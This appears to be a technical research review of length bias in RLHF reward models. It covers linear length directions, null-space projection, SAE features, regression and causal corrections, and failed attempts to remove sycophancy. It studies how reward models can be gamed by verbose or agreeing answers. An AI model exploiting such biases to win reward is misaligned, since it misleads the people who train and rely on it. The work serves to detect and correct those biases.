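For length, this damage is easy to mistake for success. A judge will notice when a model stops talking like a pirate and starts producing nonsense, but a token count doesn't distinguish nonsense from a longer answer. At layer 16 in the GSM8K experiment, answers kept getting longer as the push increased, until almost none of them ended. The usual quality check wouldn't have caught this, because at +8 the unsteered model still gave each token a typical probability of 76%, perhaps because repetitive text is easy to predict. This is why Stolfo and colleagues treated unusually predictable text as a warning sign.

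### A request is not a default

Another problem is that a vector built from an instruction can represent what the instruction mentions rather than the requested behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues tried to stop Phi-3 from using certain words with vectors built in the same way as the conciseness vector, from prompts such as "do not use the word *fish*". Many of these vectors raised the score of the forbidden word. Subtracting a vector built from requests to include the word worked better.

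The conciseness vector shortens answers, but it may do so by putting the model in the state it would be in if the user had asked for brevity. Preference tuning changes how much a model writes when nobody has mentioned length. A model could have one mechanism for following length requests and another that sets its usual length, and the conciseness vector might only affect the first. The vector also shortens answers in a base model, but this doesn't settle which mechanism it affects, because a base model may have learned about requests for brevity from its training text.

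The vector from Merzouk and colleagues is more suitable because it comes from answers to prompts that didn't request a particular length. However, those answers mostly responded to different questions, so the vector may partly represent how much work a problem takes. Sampling many answers to the same neutral prompt from one model, then comparing the activations for its long and short answers, could avoid both problems. If preference tuning lengthens answers by shifting activations along the resulting direction, a tuned model's activations should lie further along it than those of the model it started from, and shifting them back by that amount should undo much of the extra length.

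## Do reward models carry a linear direction for length?

Several reward models have a direction that separates long answers from short ones almost perfectly. In one older model, removing such a direction eliminated nearly all the correlation between reward and length. In four newer models, removing it raised that correlation slightly, because the direction had been lowering the scores of long answers.

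### What a linear score makes possible

In a text-writing model, a direction affects length only indirectly, through later layers, token probabilities and hundreds of random draws. A reward model reads the finished answer once and computes its score from the last hidden state $h$:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

For any unit vector $p$, we can split $h$ into its component along $p$ and the remainder $h_\perp$:

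$$r = (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h) + w \cdot h_\perp + b$$

The first term is the direction's contribution to the score. The factor $w \cdot p$ is fixed for a given reward model, while $p \cdot h$ depends on the answer. Suppose that $p$ tracks length, $w \cdot p = 0.5$, and the projections of a concise and a verbose answer are 2 and 6. Length then adds 1 point to the concise answer's score and 3 points to the verbose one's. If the answers are otherwise equal, this 2-point gap gives the verbose answer an 88% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula.

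Removing the direction from the hidden state has the same effect as editing the weights of the score:

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

In the example, both contributions become zero and the chance returns to 50%.

If a model's rewards correlate with length, then projections onto $w$ do too, even if $w$ also reflects other qualities. Finding a direction that correlates with length is therefore trivial in such a model. The more important question is whether some direction tracks length and can be removed without harming the rest of the model's judgement.

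### Concise and verbose answers to maths problems

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models carry a linear direction for length. The oldest, released by OpenAssistant in 2023, is based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

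Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words). The same model then wrote a longer version of each correct answer, averaging 477 words. The length direction is the mean last hidden state at the final token of the verbose correct answers, minus the same mean for the concise correct answers. Both versions solve the same problem correctly, so topic and correctness should largely cancel out. But the model was told to add explanation and context as well as words, so the direction may represent elaboration as much as length.

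A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The table shows how often each model did so, before and after the removal of its length direction:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
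| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length. It did well with verbose correct answers only because they were longer, and it fell back to roughly chance without the length direction.

The four newer models made the opposite mistake. AllenAI's model often preferred a wrong answer to a correct one that was too wordy. Fein and colleagues trace this to the training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. That curation seems to have overcorrected. Removing the direction recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy in AllenAI's model and in the two Qwen-based ones. In Skywork's Llama-based model, it recovered only 2 of the 7.5 points lost, and this gain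 was not statistically significant.

Some of this improvement follows from arithmetic. With a linear score, the average reward gap between verbose and concise answers is $w \cdot v$, where $v$ is the difference in means. Since $p$ points the same way as $v$, removing $p$ makes that gap exactly zero on the answers used to compute $v$, whatever $v$ represents. The newer models' accuracy on concise answers is more informative. It moved by less than a point, so the direction carried little information needed to judge those answers. The remaining accuracy gaps need another explanation. For example, rewriting may spread the scores out, so that more correct answers score below the incorrect answers they are compared with, even when the average is unchanged.

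### The same direction on other answers

To find out whether the direction works beyond maths, the team applied it to RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to rank a good answer above worse ones on a wide range of prompts:

| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
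| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |

For DeBERTa, a direction from maths answers removed most of the correlation on quite different texts, which is the study's best evidence that a length direction can generalise.

Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and accuracy stayed there when the team also removed directions for hedging and for an answer's position in a list. The team counts a loss as acceptable if it is reliably smaller than 5 points, a generous margin that is about the spread between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points, and the average difference between its scores for good and bad answers shrank from 2.81 to 2.49, so the direction probably carried some information about quality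 in that model.

The correlation rose in all four newer models, though only AllenAI's increase was statistically significant. Fein and colleagues regard this rise as the intended effect. The direction had been lowering the scores of long answers, so removing it raised those scores.

That explanation is sound but incomplete, because these models already gave longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2 and lower scores on GSM8K. A single length direction can't produce both results. Since $w \cdot p$ is constant, a direction whose projection rises with length in every text must either always raise the scores of longer answers or always lower them. The positive correlation must therefore come at least partly from other directions, perhaps ones that respond to quality. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, some of which need longer answers. Even a judge with no length bias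 could show a positive correlation if the better answers in the benchmark tend to be longer.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Best-of-N selection avoids the pooling problem because it compares only answers to the same prompt. A language model generates $N$ answers to the prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

For this test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 293 conversational prompts from AlpacaEval, and the team built a new direction by comparing the two longest answers with the two shortest. These answers differ in length as ordinary samples do, because no rewriting prompt was used. The team then tested the direction on 512 other prompts with 64 answers each. In a similar test on GSM8K, they fitted a direction on 512 questions and tested it on 807 others. The table gives the average correlation between reward and length within each prompt.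 The length-adjusted win rate compares the answers picked after removing the direction with those picked before, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate | GSM8K: correlation | GSM8K: correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
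| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models had very little length bias left within a prompt. Even for Skywork's Llama-based model, which had a correlation of 0.134, less than 2% of the variance in rewards was associated with length.

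AllenAI's reward model had slightly penalised length on AlpacaEval. When the correlation between its rewards and answer length moved towards zero, the model got worse at picking answers. The penalty seems to have helped it avoid poor ones.

These results show that a direction works on new prompts of the same kind. They don't show that a direction built from maths data works for choosing between conversational answers, because the team built a new one for AlpacaEval. The team explains that the data used to build the direction matters for open-ended prompts.

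They also tested an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how reward varies with length across many answers and subtracts the estimate. On AlpacaEval, it cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. A reward model can therefore look unbiased across a dataset and still favour short or long answers to individual prompts.

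### How many directions does length take up?

Fein and colleagues also ran one round of iterative null-space projection, using linear classifiers to distinguish the verbose answers from the concise ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random verbose answer above a random concise one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | First classifier | After removing one direction |
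|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |

In AllenAI's model, one direction held essentially all the information that a linear classifier could use to tell verbose answers from concise ones. In the smallest Skywork model, this information is spread over at least two directions. The team removed only one, so we don't know how many there are in total. The task was also easy, because the verbose answers were almost three times as long as the concise ones. Telling a 170-word answer from a 200-word one might involve other directions.

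In Skywork's Llama-based model, a classifier could separate verbose and concise answers almost perfectly, yet removing the difference in means hardly changed the model's accuracy on verbose answers. The formula for the score allows this if $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $p$, because the hidden state can then encode length very clearly while that encoding has almost no effect on the score.

### Why sycophancy was harder to remove

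The same method failed on sycophancy, which here means preferring answers that agree with the user. The team added a suggested answer to each question and built a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies. They wanted reward models to stop rewarding agreement with wrong suggestions but keep rewarding agreement with right ones.

Removing the direction usually reduced endorsement of both wrong and right suggestions. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, Skywork's Qwen3-8B model's endorsement of wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its endorsement of right ones also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, however, AllenAI's model endorsed more wrong suggestions (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and far fewer right ones (from 96.3% to 27.6%).

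Fein and colleagues conclude that length bias is simple enough for a linear correction and sycophancy is not. Their classifiers partly support this, since they separated harmful from helpful agreement poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. But telling those two kinds of agreement apart requires knowing whether the user is right, whereas the length classifier only had to tell long answers from short ones. Agreement itself may well lie along one direction, because the removal affected it strongly.

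A similar problem would probably arise for verbosity in the strict sense of using unnecessary words. Removing a length direction changes the score for extra words in the same way whether or not the question needs them. Penalising only the unnecessary ones would require a direction that also depends on the content.

### Reward can curve with length along a straight direction

Reward is often not proportional to the number of tokens. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the HH data. They also trained a small network to predict the reward from an answer's token count alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

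Their correction alternates between two steps. The small network first updates its curve to match the current rewards. The reward model then trains on human preferences as usual, with an extra term that pushes its scores to be uncorrelated with the curve. They compared this with an ordinary reward model and with two corrections that assume a straight line. One subtracts a fixed amount per token, and the other, ODIN, trains separate scores for length and quality. The table shows accuracy on held-out preferences, depending on which answer was longer, and the average length of the answer each reward model picked out of eight:

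| Reward model | Qwen: preferred answer longer | Qwen: preferred answer shorter | Qwen: length picked | Gemma: length picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 tokens | 179 tokens |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 tokens | 158 tokens |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 tokens | 168 tokens |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 tokens | 123 tokens |

The fitted curve gave the most balanced accuracy, and answers chosen with it had the best length-controlled win rates with both models. This doesn't prove that the curve's shape is the reason, because the methods also differ in other ways. Repeating the same training with a straight line in place of the curve would be a fairer test. The curve was also fitted to answers pooled across different prompts, so very short answers may have scored badly because they were unhelpful.

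A curved relation between reward and token count is compatible with a linear direction, because the score is linear in the hidden state but the hidden state can depend nonlinearly on the text. Suppose $w \cdot p$ = 0.5 and the projection $p \cdot h$ is 1 for a 50-token answer, 2 for 100 tokens, and 2.2 for both 200 and 400 tokens. The direction then contributes 0.5, 1, 1.1 and 1.1 points. This contribution rises steeply and then flattens, like the fitted curves, and removing $p$ removes the whole curve. A fixed penalty per token couldn't do that, because a penalty large enough to cancel the early rise would punish long answers much too heavily.

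Here, "linear" means that length contributes along one direction, independently of the rest of the hidden state, though each extra token need not change the reward by the same amount. A reward model that rewarded long essays but penalised long calculations would not be linear in this sense, unless the projection itself depended on the type of text. The newer models' opposite behaviour on GSM8K and RewardBench 2 could be a sign of this.

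Comparing only long and short answers can also miss a nonlinear relationship between length and score. Removing the difference in means equalises the two groups' average scores, but answers of medium length could still score higher than both. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) simplifies length even further, to a label for which of two answers is longer. Its training method tries to remove that information from the difference between the answers' hidden states.

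### What sparse autoencoders have found

A difference in means finds a length direction only because researchers sort the answers by length first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this sorting. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. If length were one of the basic units of a reward model's representations, it might appear as one of these features.

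Researchers have not clearly found a linear direction for length in reward models. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Among the features they describe, those that respond to content such as calculations and programming or ethical considerations raise the score, while those that respond to offensive language or harmful advice lower it. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a reward model for safety and kept only features that GPT-4o rated highly relevant to safety. They also divided their safety scores by the number of tokens.

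Neither study looked for a length feature, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists. The labeling method may also have missed one. In both studies, GPT-4o judged each feature from passages that activate it. A length feature would be active in long answers on any topic, so short excerpts from those answers would seem to have nothing in common.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs trained on another reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to find which features raise or lower its score. A commenter in the discussion of that work notes that shortening an answer to test the effect of length can also remove the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which may affect the reward on its own. Fein and colleagues take their direction from the final token of each answer, so if verbose rewrites tend to end differently, the direction could partly reflect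 those endings.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison between SAE features and length labels in *BiasReducer*. They trained an ordinary SAE on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, then found the features that best matched seven attributes, including length, verbosity and formatting. The average correlation on held-out data was only 0.26. It rose to 0.55 when they assigned one feature to each attribute and trained it on measured differences and controlled rewrites. For length, they used word counts and rewrites that made answers longer or shorter. Both figures are averages over all seven attributes, so the correlation for length may be higher or lower.

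Even a well-matched feature was a poor guide to what the score uses. Removing the feature's own direction from $w$ improved accuracy by about half a point on each of three bias benchmarks. They got gains of 6 to 16 points by removing the covariance between the hidden state and the feature's activation $z$ instead:

$$C = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z), \qquad w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

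With $\lambda$ = 1, this is null-space projection along $C$. If $z$ were 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, $C$ would point along the difference in means, so this method generalises the one that Fein and colleagues used. It has the same weakness, because $C$ includes anything that tends to vary with length. That may even help on these benchmarks, which test whether a reward model prefers a better answer to one with more appealing style.

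### Other layers

The results so far concern the last hidden state, but the score also depends on earlier layers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) ranks neurons by how strongly they correlate with several biases. The neurons tied to length are mostly in the query projections, the part of attention that helps select what information each position takes from the rest of the text. The neurons tied to most other biases are often in the MLPs. This fits the earlier finding that a running token count appears in the output of attention. However, the correlation doesn't show that these neurons cause the length bias.

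Editing earlier layers is riskier. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models' preference for Markdown formatting such as bold text and bullet points. The SAE features that responded to formatting were mostly in layers 1 to 3, and suppressing ten of them raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on questions where the wrong answer had better formatting. But subtracting the average activation difference between formatted and plain answers at each edited layer lowered overall accuracy from about 70% to between 48% and 60%.

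This failure is weak evidence about removing a direction from the last hidden state. Subtracting the same vector from every answer's last hidden state would lower every score by the same amount and change no ranking. After a subtraction in an earlier layer, the rest of the network has to process shifted activations, and errors can build up.

### Does editing the score change what a trained model writes?

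If a direction in the reward model contributes to longer answers, editing that direction before reinforcement learning should reduce how much the answers lengthen. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested this with a reward model based on Mistral-7B. They used GRPO to train two language models, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

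| Model | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 274 words, quality 4.24 | 331 words, quality 4.29 | 285 words, quality 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 301 words, quality 3.85 | 318 words, quality 4.02 | 291 words, quality 4.01 |

Editing $w$ eliminated about 80% of the growth in the length of Qwen's answers and made Llama's slightly shorter than before training. Quality was at least as good as with the original reward model, apart from a difference of 0.01 for Llama. The rest of the reward model was identical in both runs, so linear components of its score must have caused most of the growth. Attributes other than length may have contributed, because the edit corrected for up to four attributes at once. An edit for length alone would show how much of the growth depends on the length direction.

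## Can length be separated from quality inside a model?

Researchers can in principle separate length from quality, but the usual way of finding a length direction doesn't. Good answers are often longer because they contain more, so comparing long answers with short ones also compares better answers with worse ones. Removing the resulting direction can turn a fair reward model into one that penalises length.

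### How quality gets into a length direction

Suppose a model's activations have the form

$$h = \ell u + q v$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $q$ its quality, both in standard deviations from the average, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. This model keeps the two properties perfectly apart. But in the data they have a correlation of 0.5, so an answer that is one standard deviation longer than average is typically half a standard deviation better.

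We now split the answers by length. If the long ones average $\ell = 1$ and the short ones $\ell = -1$, their average qualities are 0.5 and −0.5. The difference in means is therefore $2u + v$, and the unit vector in that direction is $p = (2u + v)/\sqrt{5}$. Projecting out $p$ removes $(u \cdot p)^2 = 80\%$ of $u$'s squared norm and 20% of $v$'s.

The damage is worse than the 20% suggests. Take a reward model that scores quality alone, so that $r = v \cdot h = q$. After the projection, its score is

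$$r' = q - (v \cdot p)(p \cdot h) = q - \tfrac{1}{5}(2\ell + q) = 0.8q - 0.4\ell$$

The original model ignored length, but after the projection, the longer of two equally good answers gets the lower score. The projection also reduces the score's correlation with length from 0.5 to zero, so anyone who checked only the correlation would think it had fixed a biased model.

Pairs matched on quality avoid this problem. If both answers have the same quality $q$, their difference is a multiple of the length direction $u$, and projecting out $u$ leaves quality intact.

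A least-squares probe would also find $u$ here, because $u$ gives length exactly and quality adds no further information about it. If the length signal is noisy, the best probe also uses quality. For example, when the noise along $u$ has the same variance as length, the best probe points along $3u + 2v$, which contains a larger share of quality than the difference in means does.

In a real model nobody knows $q$, so every remedy has to assume something about it.

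### Pairs that differ only in length

Fein and colleagues compared correct answers with longer rewrites of them. They wanted to remove the effect of length on reward only among equally correct answers. The direction is free of quality only if quality consists entirely of correctness. If a rewrite adds a useful explanation, both versions are correct but the longer one may be better, and the direction would again include some of $v$.

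Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to hold all the content fixed while varying length. They argue that natural answers lie along a curve in the space of content and length, so a longer natural answer also differs in content, and changing only one of the two requires a deliberate edit. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers from 50,000 preference pairs. About 474,000 of the resulting comparisons change the length and keep the meaning, and about 471,000 change the meaning and keep the length.

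The test for length bias takes a pair of answers that a reward model has already scored and replaces one with a longer or shorter version that has the same meaning. If the model reverses its choice in more than half of these comparisons, the pair counts as length-biased. By this measure, 47% of the pairs were length-biased.

A flip could also occur because A won on detail, some of which may have been lost when A was cut to B's length. The team trained a classifier to catch rewrites that failed to keep the intended property fixed, but it rejected only about 1% of rewrites or fewer, so either the rewrites were very good or the classifier missed bad ones.

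They then retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the biased pairs, with corrected labels. Its accuracy on pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter answer rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, and it averaged 50.6% on the general benchmark RewardBench. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the training seems to have removed the preference for length without adding much ability to judge quality. Even so, a language model trained with the new reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the old reward model, and its answers were 45% shorter. Perhaps the old preference for length did so much harm that a weak but fairer reward model was an improvement.

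### Regression and orthogonalisation

Correcting a reward model's scores takes less work than changing the model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction that Fein and colleagues used as a comparison. The correction fits a locally weighted regression of reward on length to answers the reward model has already scored. It raised performance on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

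This method treats any tendency for reward to rise with length as bias. In the example above, regressing the fair score $r = q$ on length gives a slope of 0.5 and leaves $q - 0.5\ell$. That ranks answers the same way as $0.8q - 0.4\ell$, so the regression wrongly penalizes length, just as the projection does. Regressing on both length and quality and subtracting only the length term would avoid this, but it requires a measure of quality other than the reward model, which was itself meant to measure quality.

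In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied the regression to five reward models and found signs of overcorrection. Among AlpacaEval answers to the same prompt, all four newer models favoured shorter answers after the regression, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after the regression, and one model's accuracy at picking a correct solution fell by 3.6 points.

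Another idea is to find a quality direction as well, and subtract from the length direction whatever the two share. This is Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation. But a quality direction from the same data has the same problem. Splitting the answers by quality gives $u + 2v$, and the subtraction gives

$$(2u + v) - \tfrac{4}{5}(u + 2v) = 1.2u - 0.6v$$

which points along $2u - v$. The subtraction has gone too far, and the direction now contains negative quality. Only a clean quality direction, for example from pairs of equal length, would leave $u$. The table shows what each method does to a reward model that scores quality alone:

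| Method | Direction removed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Long minus short answers | $2u + v$ | $0.8q - 0.4\ell$ |
| Regressing the score on length | none | $q - 0.5\ell$ |
| Orthogonalising against a quality split | $2u - v$ | $0.8q + 0.4\ell$ |
| Pairs matched on quality | $u$ | $q$ |

Fein and colleagues use Gram-Schmidt when they remove several biases at once, so that they don't subtract the overlap between two directions twice. This does not protect quality, because each direction still carries whatever quality was in it. Making two directions perpendicular also doesn't make the properties they measure independent. In the example, $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, but length and quality are correlated.

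### Removing directions repeatedly

Iterative null-space projection is meant to remove information that a single projection leaves behind. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can destroy the information one wants to keep.

Their example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from two features, one for profession and one for gender. At first it uses only the profession feature. To remove gender, researchers train a probe to predict it. Even if the gender feature alone predicts gender perfectly, the probe can give some weight to profession, because that widens the margin between the two groups for a few borderline cases. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the two features, and the classifier may treat two people with the same profession differently because of their gender. Further rounds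 of projection can't undo the mixing, and each one shrinks the activations until nothing is left.

The proof assumes that the probe is a maximum-margin classifier, but experiments on ordinary text classifiers agreed with it. The procedure removed more useful information when the unwanted property correlated more strongly with the main task, and in the worst cases the classifier did no better than guessing.

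This also weakens an argument that removal experiments rely on. If a reward model gets worse after researchers remove a length direction, the model may have been using length, or the projection may have removed some information about quality. Kumar and colleagues make this criticism of amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT.

### Causal regularisation

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build the separation of length from quality into the reward model's training. They want the reward to be counterfactually invariant to length, meaning that it wouldn't change if only the answer's length did. Checking this directly requires rewritten answers, which they consider too hard to produce, so they use the weaker condition that the reward should have the same distribution for long and short answers.

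To enforce it, they sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how different two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward could meet this condition without being invariant. A reward could also be invariant without meeting the condition, which is at least as serious a problem. In the example, $q$ is invariant because padding an answer doesn't change its quality, but long answers still have higher $q$ on average. The penalty would therefore penalize the correct reward. Invariance implies the condition only if nothing else connects length with quality, and that assumption fails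 when harder questions need longer answers.

A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This helps because preferred answers can then be longer as a group, but quality still varies within each group.

Llama-3 8B trained with PPO on either version had higher win rates at a given answer length than when trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. With a larger $\lambda$, the answers that the reward model ranked highest were shorter. That could mean less bias towards long answers or a new bias against them, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. For other biases, the choice of version mattered a great deal. The conditional version was much better at reducing a planted habit of agreeing with the user. But in a test on film reviews, it lowered average accuracy on reviews containing a planted cue from about 74% to 58%, while the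 unconditional version raised it to 88%.

### A reasoning feature that tracked finished answers

The same confound can affect features that researchers believe represent quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,000 "good" solutions (reward of at least 2) and 1,000 "bad" ones (at most 0.5) from GRPO training runs, where rewards ranged from −1 to 3. They excluded broken text, but the good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, against 453 for the bad ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations at layer 22.

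The silhouette score measures how well the features separate the groups. It is near 0 when the groups overlap completely and 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 with all the features, and 0.79 when only the features that individually separated the groups were kept and plotted. The higher score is less impressive than it looks, because those features were chosen for the same property the score measures.

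They checked what else could separate the groups by training simple classifiers that never saw the activations:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

Almost all the good solutions (99%) had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the two groups. Its silhouette score was 0.012, and selecting the 50 features that differed most between the groups only raised it to 0.02. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the 0.79 score mostly reflects whether a solution was complete, and that their autoencoder had fitted this particular dataset.

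The controls clearly undermine the claim that the features track reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that completeness is the main explanation. The three structural cues reach 0.70, with a wide margin of error of 0.20, and the text classifier does better even without the answer formatting. The gap could come from topic, vocabulary or actual differences in reasoning. The study also used single runs and no causal interventions. An autoencoder trained the same way on unfiltered solutions would show whether selecting by reward mattered.

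Length alone was a weak predictor despite the large difference in medians, probably because some bad solutions were very long. Removing the problem would therefore have required matching the groups on completeness as well as length.

### Should reward be uncorrelated with length?

Many corrections for length bias aim for a reward uncorrelated with length. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder that keeps a reward model from learning what people want, and Wang and colleagues treat it as irrelevant to the true reward. Others think this view is wrong about what readers like in long answers.

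Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's view of quality is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers traits such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

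In one experiment, GPT-4 answered questions under various instructions and then judged those answers against its ordinary ones, so a 50% win rate means no preference. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, although their information mass was similar to that of ordinary answers. Answers that covered the topic thoroughly beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

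This is fairly good evidence that the judge doesn't simply count words. It is weaker evidence that the judge has no length bias, since an answer repeated three times is so strange that even a judge with a mild bias toward length would reject it. The judge was a language model, so the results don't directly measure what people value.

To remove the effect of length from evaluations, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. DPO still improved the Tülu 2 models under this comparison, but by less than on the ordinary AlpacaEval. Length therefore accounted for only part of DPO's apparent benefit.

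Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that how a reward model should treat length depends on the question. A request for a simple explanation may need a long answer, while a narrow factual question doesn't. Their reward model has one output for quality and another for length, and a third part sets how much the length output counts based on the prompt. They force the quality output to be uncorrelated with length. This alone would cause the problem in the example, but adding length back can fix it. If the quality output is $q - 0.5\ell$, adding $0.5\ell$ restores $q$.

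They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two standard corrections on WebGPT, then trained a language model with each:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Length after training | Wins / losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% / 28% |

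Bu and colleagues say that the two standard corrections overcorrect. Both corrections reduced overall accuracy, and the model trained on balanced data wrote answers even shorter than the SFT model's 198. But these results don't show that a correlation of zero is the wrong target, because the adaptive model came closest to it. A reward model can reach zero by ignoring length everywhere or by using it differently for different prompts, and the correlation doesn't distinguish the two.

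A further objection applies to their report that the corrections did worse on "length-sensitive" pairs. They defined these pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without looking at what the prompt needed. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and don't count it as a loss. Those pairs made up 58% of their test data, and a model that ranked answers purely by length would score 100% on them, so an unbiased model should do worse there than a length-biased one.

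*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* also distinguishes what people prefer about the content from what length they asked for. If a user asks for 500 words, a reward that rises with length up to 500 words isn't biased.

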